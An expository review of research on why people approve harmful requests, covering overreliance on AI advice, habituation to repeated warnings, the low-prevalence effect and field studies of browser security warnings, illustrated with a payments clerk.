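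Fluent language may give people a false sense that a question is settled. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gave people access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Access alone nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even where reading the advice was optional. Without a reward for accuracy, people also became much more confident and much less accurate. The paper suggests that the fluent response made people stop deliberating too early. That is reasonable, but the effect could also have occurred because the advice came from an AI or because it gave a definite answer. *The Decision to Verify* cites a similar result for product research, in which people using a chatbot-based search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong.

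Citations can be a better cue because a reader can follow them. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations increased people's trust in an AI's right and wrong answers alike, while sources encouraged people to accept correct answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. But if the clerk's request includes "see contract, section 4" and she doesn't open the contract, the reference may still reassure her, whether or not section 4 mentions a bank account.

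People also take a few correct results at the start as a cue to trust the rest. An approver might check the first ten payments in a batch, find them all correct and approve the other ninety unread. If 5% of the payments are wrong, ten randomly chosen ones will all be correct about 60% of the time. If 25% are wrong, this will still happen about 6% of the time. And the first ten may not be typical, especially if someone who knows how the office works has placed a fraudulent payment further down.

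The relative strength of these cues is uncertain. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), who work with the US standards agency NIST and Walmart, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees to test 26 cues of five types. Of these employees, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people showed no difference in clicking between the types of cue, though final results could change that. For now, it would be unwise to assume that removing one cue, such as a copied logo, would make people much safer.

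### When a cue is good enough

A trust heuristic is sound when the cue is much more common among safe actions than among harmful ones, and when nobody can fake it cheaply. The rule for updating odds makes this precise:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × h / f

where the odds are those of a request being honest, h is the share of honest requests that show the cue, and f is the share of fraudulent requests that show it.

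Suppose again that 5% of requests to change a supplier's account are fraudulent, so the odds that a request is honest are 19 to 1. If 95% of honest requests come from an email address the company has on file and only 5% of fraudulent ones do, this cue multiplies the odds by 19, to 361 to 1. Only about 1 in 362 requests with the cue is then fraudulent. Now suppose that criminals learn to make every fraudulent request appear to come from such an address. The odds for a request with the cue are then only about 18 to 1, so about 1 in 19 is fraudulent. The clerk sees the same address in both cases, so even if she wants to be 99% sure before she approves, she may approve both times, although in the second case the cue justifies being only about 95% sure.

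A cue that is reliable for one action can be useless for another. A familiar supplier's name is good evidence on an ordinary invoice if the software sends the money to the account already on file, because a criminal who copied the name would gain nothing. The name is almost worthless on a request to change that account, because a criminal who copied it could redirect the payments to themselves. Someone who has approved hundreds of ordinary invoices by name may approve an account change the same way.

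Track records are harder to fake than names, but a supplier can behave honestly on small orders to build trust and then cheat on a large one. In the updating rule, this early honesty makes f almost as large as h.

### Skipping checks with time to spare

People also rely on machines when they aren't busy. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people who could use AI for simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. They often chose the AI even when it saved no meaningful time or effort. On average, they overestimated how much it saved and underestimated how often they used it. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again in the same session. Since habit and overestimated savings can lead people to rely on a machine even when their mental load is light, reducing the clerk's load might help less than she or her manager would expect.

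Extra time doesn't guarantee better decisions either. CybSafe summarises a study of 127 psychology students in which those who spent longer on each email found more signs of phishing but were no better at deciding which emails were phishing. A person can notice an odd greeting and an unfamiliar link and still find innocent explanations for both.

Motivation affects how much people rely on AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy partly restored their readiness to withhold an answer. The paper concludes that AI advice had reduced their willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. Higher pay also reduced overreliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But motivation can't supply information that a prompt leaves out.

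Expertise helps in some settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people with more clinical experience relied less on the AI's advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring situations with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When they saw only the AI's label, the tutors still made the wrong decision in 66.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for the others (p = 0.034). When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly.

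The evidence on whether skill protects people from phishing is mixed. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a survey of research on human factors in security, links fatigue and stress to more clicks on phishing links, but also cites studies in which more proficient users were more susceptible, possibly because they felt confident enough to stop looking sooner. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people relied less on the AI if they were more confident when working alone, but more if they felt more confident while using it. An experienced clerk may similarly recognise a wrong price at a glance, and feel just as sure about a bank account that her experience doesn't help her judge.

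## How repetition and rare threats reduce attention

The clerk answers about 7,500 payment requests a year, and nearly all of them are legitimate. This can lead her to miss a fraud in two ways. She may stop looking at requests properly because they look alike. This is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequence. Or she may read a request closely, notice something odd and approve it anyway, because odd requests have almost always turned out to be fine. Researchers call the result the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

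In principle, signal detection theory can be used to distinguish these two causes. If the clerk stops looking, she takes in less information and her d′ falls. If she instead starts to want stronger evidence of fraud before refusing a request, her d′ stays the same but she refuses fewer requests, both honest and fraudulent. The remedies also differ. A new colour on the prompt may make her look at the account number again, but it gives her no new reason to think the account belongs to a criminal.

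### How people stop seeing a warning

Researchers used to infer habituation, or getting used to a warning, from whether people ignored warnings they had seen before. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, observed it directly by showing people the same warnings repeatedly in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second showing and fell further with later ones. In an earlier scanning study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) had found a similar decline, which was steeper for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, and that people who tune out warnings aren't necessarily lazy or careless.

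A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, or whether people who look less also decide worse. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two longer experiments that examined both questions. The experiments relied on a theory in which the brain forms a model of a stimulus and automatically compares later ones with it. The response weakens when they match closely and recovers when they don't. This weakening, called habituation, happens without awareness and affects whether a person notices what is on the screen. The paper distinguishes it from habit, which comes later and is a learned action such as clicking "approve" without thinking.

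In the first experiment, 15 people each lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how severe each one was. Twenty warnings always looked the same, and the other 20 changed in appearance. The changes were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average number of fixations per viewing fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, and activity in several brain regions also fell.

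Attention partly recovered overnight. The first time people saw a warning each day, they made 0.37 more fixations on average than at the last showing the day before, about half the estimated loss over a day's four showings. The scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days but none on the fifth. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the loss of fixations by about a third within a day and a fifth across days, but didn't improve overnight recovery.

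The second experiment measured the decisions of 102 students, who used their own Android phones for three weeks to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw 7,248 permission screens, about five per person per day, and 2,695 of these included a forbidden permission.

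| Permission screen | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance each time | 87% | 76% |

With the unchanging screen, students at first installed about one in eight risky apps, but later installed nearly half. The decline occurred even though threats were common, with more than a third of the screens being risky throughout. Time off helped here as well. The odds that a student rejected a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, although this estimate was imprecise.

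None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty. That would be a change of belief, which is closer to the low-prevalence effect than to habituation. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet performance fell much less in the group with the changing screen. This is a good argument that changed beliefs don't explain the 21-point gap between the groups, since only the appearance of the warnings differed. Performance in the changing-screen group still fell from 87% to 76%, and changed beliefs could account for some of that drop. However, students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 when the experiment ended.

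People who have stopped looking can miss a change in the text. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its message changed, only 14% noticed immediately. If the clerk's software shows "Bank details unchanged" on hundreds of requests in a row, she may not notice when the line changes to "Bank details changed".

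### Habituation to one prompt affects others

People can also be habituated to a prompt they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording reduced consent, and so did buttons that made the choice sound voluntary. Users were more likely to accept the more the dialog resembled the licence agreements that most software requires before installation. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory agreements had trained people to accept anything in that format. This is a plausible inference, since they varied the dialog but not people's past exposure.

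Whether people accept something can depend very little on whether they understand it. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* reports a 2026 experiment in which people took a quiz on a privacy policy. When they were free to consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% did. This doesn't prove habituation, because they may have wanted the service.

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues varied how many notifications people saw before a security warning. They had 600 people recruited online sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a notification showed their score and they had to click "continue". For half the participants, the security warning replaced the very first notification. The other half saw 14 notifications before the warning appeared in place of the next one.

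One warning, a request to reveal the user's location, looked very much like the score notification. About 25% of people allowed it when it came first and about 46% when it came after the notifications. For a slightly less similar warning about a browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, though this could be due to chance. Two file messages that looked quite different showed no clear increase. To test for tiredness, the researchers showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck. People responded to the duck no faster after 14 notifications than after none, so tiredness probably wasn't the cause. They may still have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

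A longer study under the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another scanning experiment. It found that this carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification, and that making the two look different or require different responses reduces it. Software companies usually want all their dialogs to match, so each "Invoice saved" message the clerk dismisses could make her a little less likely to notice a request to change a bank account.

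### Why rare threats call for stronger evidence

Now suppose that the clerk does look. She sees a new account number and a vague note, and has to decide whether they are suspicious enough to refuse. The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to see it on a fraudulent request than on an honest one. To keep average costs as low as possible, she should refuse when this ratio is greater than

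β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of an unsafe approval)

where p is again the base rate. This follows from the rule for updating odds: refusing is cheaper when the odds of fraud given the evidence, multiplied by the cost of an unsafe approval, exceed the cost of a wrongful refusal.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, (1 − p)/p is about 1.9 when p is 34% and 999 when p is 1 in 1,000. If the harm from each kind of mistake is the same in both cases, the evidence that a request is harmful has to be about 515 times as strong in the second case before refusing makes sense.

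The table shows the effect on errors for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is somewhat better than people did in the best condition of Hossain and colleagues' agent experiment. It assumes that a wrongful refusal costs $20, that an unsafe approval costs $5,000, and that the evidence follows the standard bell curve.

| Base rate | β | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
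| 34% | 0.008 | 0.03% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 38% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 80% | 0.2% |

The reviewer can tell harmful actions from safe ones equally well in every row and always makes the choice with the lowest expected loss. The reviewer approves most of the harmful actions in the bottom row because the evidence is weak and the only options are to allow or refuse, not because of carelessness. If the clerk can also call the supplier, a suspicion too weak to justify refusing a payment may still justify a ten-minute call.

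An approver sets the wrong threshold when she misjudges p or weighs the costs differently from her employer. If an angry supplier would trouble the clerk as much as a fraud that her company pays for, she weighs the two costs equally. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, β is then 999, and with a d′ of 2 she would approve more than 99% of the frauds.

People can also stop judging individual cases when the evidence is weak. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier research which found that operators whose systems gave them too little information to confirm an alarm tended to comply with every alarm or ignore every alarm. This saved time but reduced accuracy.

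### Experiments with rare targets

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also showed it.

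Comparing fingerprints is closer to the clerk's task because it also involves checking one thing against another. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when targets made up half of the cases, so misses can evidently rise well before targets become rare. Trainees and novices did not differ significantly.

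Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the same pattern with email threats. People doing simulated office work handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more steeply as attacks became rarer. The security company Kaspersky cautions that the study had only 33 participants, all students. At the 1% rate, each would have seen three attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

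Sawyer and Hancock conclude that when an automated filter removes most attacks, the rest become rarer and people become worse at spotting them. This applies only to filters that remove harmful messages. A rule that automatically approves routine payments increases the share of harmful payments among those left for people to review.

A higher threshold may not explain all the misses. Studies usually find that when targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, as a higher threshold would predict. Chen and Howe describe this shift as consistent across studies, but studies disagree about whether people also get worse at telling targets from other items (a lower d′). *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the extra misses in searches with moving images to how closely an item must resemble the target before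 people report it, rather than to how soon they give up looking.

People may also look less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Rarity can thus reduce attention directly, and a clerk who misses a fraud may have both problems. Some misses in easy searches are hasty key presses, which people correct if they get the chance. In harder searches, Chen and Howe report that neither letting people correct their answers nor asking them to confirm solved the problem.

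### Which remedies work, and for how long

Varying a prompt's appearance has the best field evidence, from the three weeks of the app experiment. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) also reports less habituation to varied warnings, based on the mouse movements of 80 people working on their own computers. But variation only slows the decline. The app experiment's statistical model implies that rejections would fall from 87% to 55% after about 63 unchanging screens or 142 varied ones. If the clerk's attention faded at the same rate per prompt, with 30 requests a day she would reach that point in about five days with varied prompts, instead of two with unchanging ones. That is a rough extrapolation from students who saw about five screens a day. Constantly changing prompts might also make it harder for her to recognise a fake one.

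The same evidence suggests showing fewer prompts. Bravo-Lillo and others found in an online experiment that displaying a dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change in it to about a third. Field evidence is indirect, but students in the app experiment did better after a day without warnings. Habituation carries over between similar dialogs, so removing trivial notifications or making them look different would also help. But showing fewer prompts won't make people quicker to suspect one unless the prompts that remain are more likely to be harmful.

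Planted test items change the threshold by making targets seem more common. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues showed people 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained weapons. Among these they inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target, and after each image in those blocks they told people whether they had been right. The miss rate for the 2% images fell to the miss rate in the blocks. False alarms rose, so d′ stayed about the same. In two later studies, with cytologists (who examine cells for cancer) and baggage screeners, such blocks also improved d′. The effect wears off within a few dozen images.

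Chen and Howe tried to make it last by planting targets throughout. In two experiments with simplified images, they compared two ways of dividing the same workload. Either two people searched every image, with targets in 4% of them, or one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images with planted targets, which raised the overall rate to 44%. People knew about the planted targets and got feedback on them. With planted targets, people found more real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets (d′). Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

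More false alarms may be acceptable where a miss does far more harm than a delay. The extra work is a bigger obstacle for the clerk, who would have to check about 24 fake requests a day on top of her usual 30 for 44% to be fraudulent. The fakes would also have to resemble the real threat. In one experiment that Chen and Howe cite, frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rarer tool, but showing them water bottles on 44% of trials didn't help them find guns. Fake requests to change a bank account would probably do little to help someone spot a malicious command from an AI agent.

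Employers already plant test items at work, such as the simulated phishing emails that Jacobs and colleagues sent to Walmart employees. Those emails measured how many people clicked, which is useful in itself because approvers rarely learn about their mistakes, but they don't show that planted items improve detection of real attacks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also proposes motivation and deliberately inaccurate feedback as remedies. Inaccurate feedback seems hard to justify in a workplace, where people need to know how well they are doing.

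Rotating reviewers has the weakest support. The closest evidence is the partial recovery after a day's break, which in the scanner had disappeared by the fifth day. A rested reviewer would still face the same base rate and have the same reason to want strong evidence. Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

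### Why experiments overstate detection

In laboratory searches, half of the images typically contain a target, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, also put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Participants who see many threats in an experiment soon learn to expect them, so they refuse approval on weaker evidence than they would at work.

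In the agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposed actions were malicious, and people using the best interface approved 24% of those. If only 1% were malicious, reviewers might raise their threshold for refusing an action. A shift as large as the one that would raise misses from 7% to 30%, as Wolfe and colleagues found in X-ray searches, would increase unsafe approvals from 24% to about 60% and reduce wrongful refusals from 14% to about 2%. This is only an illustration, because approving an agent's action isn't the same task as searching an X-ray. The comparison between interfaces may well still hold when threats are rare, but the absolute detection rates would probably change.

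Experiments can also be misleading about habituation, though the direction of the error is harder to predict. A short session with few prompts may understate it because people have little time to habituate, and reviewers of agent prompts do catch fewer harmful actions as a session goes on. A session with hundreds of warnings may overstate it by compressing weeks of exposure into half an hour. Vance and colleagues found a similar pattern of decline in the scanner, with 260 images a day, and on students' phones, with about five warnings a day. Laboratory experiments may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether people habituate, even if an employer can't use them to predict how many days it will take.

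## Which security warnings change what people do

Web browsers provide unusually good field evidence about approval prompts because their makers can count how often people see a warning and how often they continue past it. A full-page warning appears before a site loads, and the person has to go back or continue. Researchers report either the click-through rate (the share of warnings that people continue past) or the adherence rate (the remaining share).

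Neither rate measures how many people decided correctly. Continuing to a fake bank's site is an unsafe approval. Adherence also includes wrongful refusals, such as when someone turns back from a genuine shop's site because its owner forgot to renew a certificate. A low click-through rate is therefore good only if the warnings are usually right.

### Accurate warnings and false alarms

Warnings about phishing and malware (harmful software) are usually right. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) explains that Chrome and Firefox checked addresses against Google's list of dangerous sites. The list contained so few errors that the ideal click-through rate for these warnings was close to zero.

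Certificate warnings are mostly false alarms. Before a secure page loads, the browser checks that the site's certificate is current, names the right site and comes from an authority the browser trusts. The check fails if an attacker on the network is impersonating the site, but also if the certificate has just expired or the clock on the user's computer is wrong. The browser usually can't distinguish these errors from an attack.

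Specialists disagree about what people should do when a certificate warning is a false alarm. Akhawe and Felt describe one view that everyone should turn back, because losing visitors gives site owners a reason to fix their certificates, so the ideal click-through rate is 0%. In the other view, the warning should help people recognise the false alarm and continue, so the ideal rate is 100%.

According to *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015), to recognise a false alarm a person needs to know that the possible attacker is on the network between the computer and the site, and that the data at risk is whatever the person keeps on that site. The person should also know that a bank is unlikely to have a misconfigured certificate, so a warning on a bank's site is more worrying than one on a neglected hobby site.

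Felt and colleagues cite cases since Herley's 2009 analysis in which certificate warnings were correct. Warnings alerted people in China to attacks on Google and the code-sharing site GitHub, and appeared in Syria when the telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. A dissident who continued past such a warning could go to prison.

### Interrupting people

A passive warning appears without interrupting what a person is doing, while an active one stops the task until the person makes a choice. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared the two kinds in *You've Been Warned*. They invited 60 people to what looked like a study of online shopping. Each person bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit card. After each purchase, the researchers sent an email that imitated the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless the person followed a link to a fake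 login page.

| Warning on the fake page | People | Followed a link | Entered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, Firefox | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Active, Internet Explorer | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Passive, Internet Explorer | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning made no detectable difference. It was a small pop-up that could take five seconds to appear and vanished if the person was typing. Six of the ten people missed it on at least one site because they were looking at the keyboard or the login box. The warning also gave no advice on what to do.

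Internet Explorer's active warning worked less well than Firefox's, apparently because it resembled the browser's certificate warning. Half the people who used that version said they had seen the warning before, and several said they always ignored it. False alarms from the certificate warning seem to have weakened a different warning that was nearly always right. However, Egelman and colleagues grouped people by the browser they already used, so some of the difference could come from the people rather than the design.

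The active warnings also protected people who didn't understand them. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it and retried the link in the email four or five times before concluding that the sites were broken. Of the people who heeded a warning, 32% still believed that the email was genuine and that they would now lose their order. They might well have fallen for the next email if no warning had appeared.

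### From the laboratory to ordinary browsing

Early experiments with certificate warnings gave discouraging results. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2009 laboratory study in which Sunshine and colleagues showed the warnings to 100 people looking up information. On their bank's site, 90% of people continued past the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% did in Firefox 3, whose full-page warning took several clicks to pass. On a university library's site, where people had less to lose, 95% continued in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3.

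The laboratory setting probably raised these figures. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the bank experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning, but only 36% of those using their own accounts did.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by collecting records of 25.4 million warnings that people met while browsing normally in 2013.

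| Type of warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. A Microsoft employee had also reported a clickthrough rate below 5% for Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads. The table's numbers come from people who had agreed to share usage data, and the Firefox certificate figure comes from users of a pre-release version. Both browsers in the table have since redesigned their certificate warnings, so it doesn't show how people respond to the current ones.

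Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate and Firefox's came from which warnings the study counted, rather than from their design. The study counted only warnings that people could override. Chrome completely blocked people at 20% of its certificate errors, including those on sites such as PayPal, while Firefox blocked them at only 1%. Chrome's figures therefore left out many of the sites where people would have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

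Firefox also remembered when a user had chosen to proceed past a certificate warning, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Suppose a person turns back from one site with a bad certificate and clicks through to another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings, for a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten, for a rate of 90%, although the person behaved identically. *A Week to Remember* later tested six policies for remembering these decisions in Chrome. It found that Chrome's adherence rate, the share of warnings that people heed, could be higher or lower than Firefox's depending only on the policy. Chrome 45 adopted one of the six. Repeating a warning that someone has already judged to be false adds no protection and makes the browser less credible.

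People paid some attention to what the warnings said. Chrome's warning named the problem, and people continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox put the same information in a later dialog, where it made little difference, probably because people had already decided. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of its certificate warnings, so a fact that should affect the decision has to be on the first screen.

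Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings and Windows users past 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers, more curious about blocked sites or patronised by the warnings.

### The redesign of Chrome's certificate warning

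Google tested how much of the gap in adherence between Chrome's and Firefox's warnings came from design. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014) reports results for six versions of Chrome's warning, shown 130,754 times in total, that varied the images, the styling and the number of steps needed to continue. Felt and colleagues attributed between a third and a half of the gap to design. A version of Firefox's warning raised adherence in Chrome to 44%.

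Felt and colleagues then rewrote the warning. The old text said that the site's certificate came from an issuer the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details, and it lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. The new layout had a bright blue button for returning to safety, and people had to click a plain "Advanced" link to see the option to continue. Felt and colleagues call this use of visual cues to promote a recommended choice "opinionated design".

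Chrome randomly assigned users of its pre-release versions to one of four warnings.

| Text | Layout | Adherence | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The clearer text raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The new layout added another 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Novelty is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, especially as most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month.

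The experiment can't show whether the blue button or the hidden override mattered more, because the layout introduced them together. Felt and colleagues report that hiding the unsafe choice had raised adherence by 2–15% in earlier studies, depending on how complicated the extra steps were. If hiding it had a similar effect here, the more prominent safe button probably accounted for much of the improvement. The researchers had expected the colour yellow to signal danger, but it did worse than grey.

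The new text barely improved comprehension. In surveys with 7,537 responses, Felt and colleagues asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 37.7% for the old text, but guessing would have scored 50%. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and more than 60% chose every type of data on the list. People understood that a warning on a banking site was more likely to mean an attack than one on a film site, but they understood this equally well with every text.

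Plain wording may have failed because the advice to keep warnings short and simple conflicts with the advice to explain who the attacker is and which data is at risk. A warning could instead use what the browser knows about the person's current task to name a specific consequence. *Contextualized web warnings, and how they cause distrust* tested such warnings with 36 people and found signs that they understood the risks better, but as its title indicates, these warnings can also make people distrustful.

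### Putting the warning next to the danger

Email services often show a warning in a banner at the top of a message, some distance from the link that could do harm. The banner may say only that the message is suspicious, without giving a reason. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019) tested warnings placed beside the suspicious link in an online experiment with 701 people. Each warning displayed the address the link led to. In some versions, the warning appeared when the person moved the pointer over the link. In the strictest version, the original link didn't work, and the person had to click the address inside the warning.

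People clicked on fewer phishing links with warnings that showed the link's real destination than with banners, and the version that disabled the link worked best. Seeing the destination while deciding whether to click makes checking easier, but people still have to know the right address to compare it with. The experiment put no warnings on legitimate links, so it can't show how often the design would lead people to wrongly avoid them.

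A follow-up, *Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025), found that making people click the address in the warning reduced clicks more than making them wait, and that combining the two reduced clicks further. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) proposes small challenges in which people say where they think a link leads before it opens. People misled by a familiar company name in the address answer incorrectly, which triggers a warning. Both papers are experiments with proposed designs, so they don't measure how often people heed the warnings in the email services they use now.

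### What people say when they continue

*You've Been Warned* found that all but three of the people who continued past a warning did so because they didn't trust it. A later study, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after they had responded to a real warning. They gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. The study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, and concluded that further progress would require correcting many smaller misunderstandings.

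This seems to contradict the evidence that people soon stop noticing repeated prompts. One explanation is that certificate warnings were infrequent. A typical Chrome user saw at most one a month, while the clerk sees about 30 payment requests a day. Another is that people habituate without being aware of it, so they can't easily report it when asked why they continued. The survey is good evidence that people often have reasons for continuing, but weaker evidence that habituation plays little part.

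One reason people click through a warning is that they trust the site. When a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, Chrome showed a malware warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement and displayed the rest, so people had no decision to make. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people disbelieved Chrome's warning because they trusted the site. This might explain why Chrome's weekly click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9%, while Firefox's hardly changed. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, found that Chrome's average rate was about a fifth and studied how browsing history and a site's reputation affect it. A warning could address this mistake by explaining that a reputable site can carry a harmful advertisement.

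### The dispute over opinionated design

Chrome's redesign persuaded many more people to turn back without teaching them much about the danger. Felt and colleagues would have preferred people to understand the danger, but their fallback was to get them to heed the warning. They defend the design by arguing that confused people should end up safe. They worry, though, that some people may miss the "Advanced" link, believe they can't continue and switch to another browser. Some participants in the 2009 laboratory study had asked to switch browsers.

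Google monitored its help pages and found no complaints from people who couldn't find the override. This is only mildly reassuring, since someone who switches browsers may never complain. Browser makers also have a commercial reason to prevent switching, and Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists this as a goal alongside user safety. It describes a redesign of Firefox's certificate warning that puts further details behind an "Advanced" button and adds a section headed "What can you do about it?"

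Whether a design should steer people to turn back depends mainly on how often its warnings are right. A design that makes people turn back more often, whether or not the danger is real, does more good than harm when the odds that a warning is true, multiplied by the loss from an attack, exceed the harm from a wrongful refusal. The same rule applies to refusing a single request.

Suppose an attack costs $500 and a wrongful refusal costs 50 cents. Turning people back then breaks even when about 1 warning in 1,000 is true. In the experiment, Chrome's new warning made about 27 more people in every 100 turn back than the old one did, or about 2,740 more per 10,000 warnings. If 99% of the warnings were true, these extra refusals would prevent about $1.36 million in losses and cost about $14 in wrongful refusals. If only 1 in 10,000 were true, they would prevent about $137 in losses and cost about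 $1,370.

Strong steering is thus easy to justify for malware and phishing warnings. Whether it is justified for certificate warnings depends on data that none of these studies had. Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether the people who turned back were the ones in danger. A design that helped people tell real attacks from false alarms would be better than one that turned people back more often regardless of the danger, but the surveys suggest that new wording alone won't achieve this.

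A browser shows a phishing warning because it has evidence against a particular site, so its recommendation to go back is justified. A prompt that appears before every payment, or before every command from an AI agent, isn't based on such evidence. A bright "Reject" button on every prompt would cause many wrongful refusals at first, and people would probably learn to look for the other button. When a supplier's bank account changes, the clerk's software could instead highlight the option to call the supplier's old number.

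### Removing false alarms at the source

Browser makers can also avoid showing false warnings. *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, a Google study by Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), examined 361 million reports of certificate errors that Chrome users had volunteered over a year. Automated rules found at least one cause for 62.8% of them. About half of these errors came from badly configured sites and half from the user's device or network. Governments ran 65 of the 100 misconfigured sites that produced the most reports, so people could learn to ignore warnings on sites they use for tasks such as paying taxes.

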